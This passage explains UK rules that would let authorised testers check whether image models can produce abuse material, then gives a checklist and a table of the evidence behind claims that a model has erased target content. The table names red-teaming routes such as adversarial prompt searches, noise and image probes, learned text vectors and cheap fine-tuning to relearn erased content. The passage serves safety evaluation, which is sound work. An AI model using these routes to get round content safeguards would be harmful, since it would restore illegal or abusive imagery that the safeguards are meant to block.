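The United States has no exemption for testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Britain has passed a law that could allow such testing, but the system isn't running yet. The relevant sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. They let the Secretary of State make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and can allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it.

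Those sections don't authorise anyone by themselves. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still implementing the defence, so a developer can't yet rely on it to generate illegal images as a safety test. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers will also be able to let relevant organisations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing.

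The power covers more than images of children. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) sets out amendments on testing models for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well. Once the system operates, authorised testers could check whether results from lawful substitutes hold for the real content. They would still be limited to a sample, since they couldn't try every input.

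### A checklist for claims of erasure

For every claim of erasure, a developer should state how many images testers generated, how many showed the target, how often the detector missed it, and how erasure affected closely related content. Testers should include the filters when testing a closed service and leave them out when testing an open-weight model. If the target is illegal to generate, testers without authorisation need a lawful substitute, and the developer should limit the claim to what they tested.

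The evidence in each row adds to that in the rows above.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Listed prompts: no target images for the prompts on a chosen list | Many images from every listed prompt, with different starting noise and separate results for each prompt | A limit on the failure rate for each prompt: about 1 percent after 299 clean images, if the detector misses nothing |
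| Any prompt: none for any text | Indirect descriptions and particular kinds of the target, plus automated searches adapted to this model, with the worst prompt and the search effort reported | Resistance to the text attacks tried, at the stated effort |
| Any input: none for any text, noise or supplied picture | Probes with chosen noise, partial and uploaded pictures, and learned text vectors, with controls to show whether a probe supplied the content itself | Resistance to those routes, but no proof that other routes fail |
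| Cheap retraining: still none after low-cost further training | The same tests after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning and after deliberate relearning, with the pictures, time and computing power used | A minimum cost for the retraining methods tried, which better methods could reduce |
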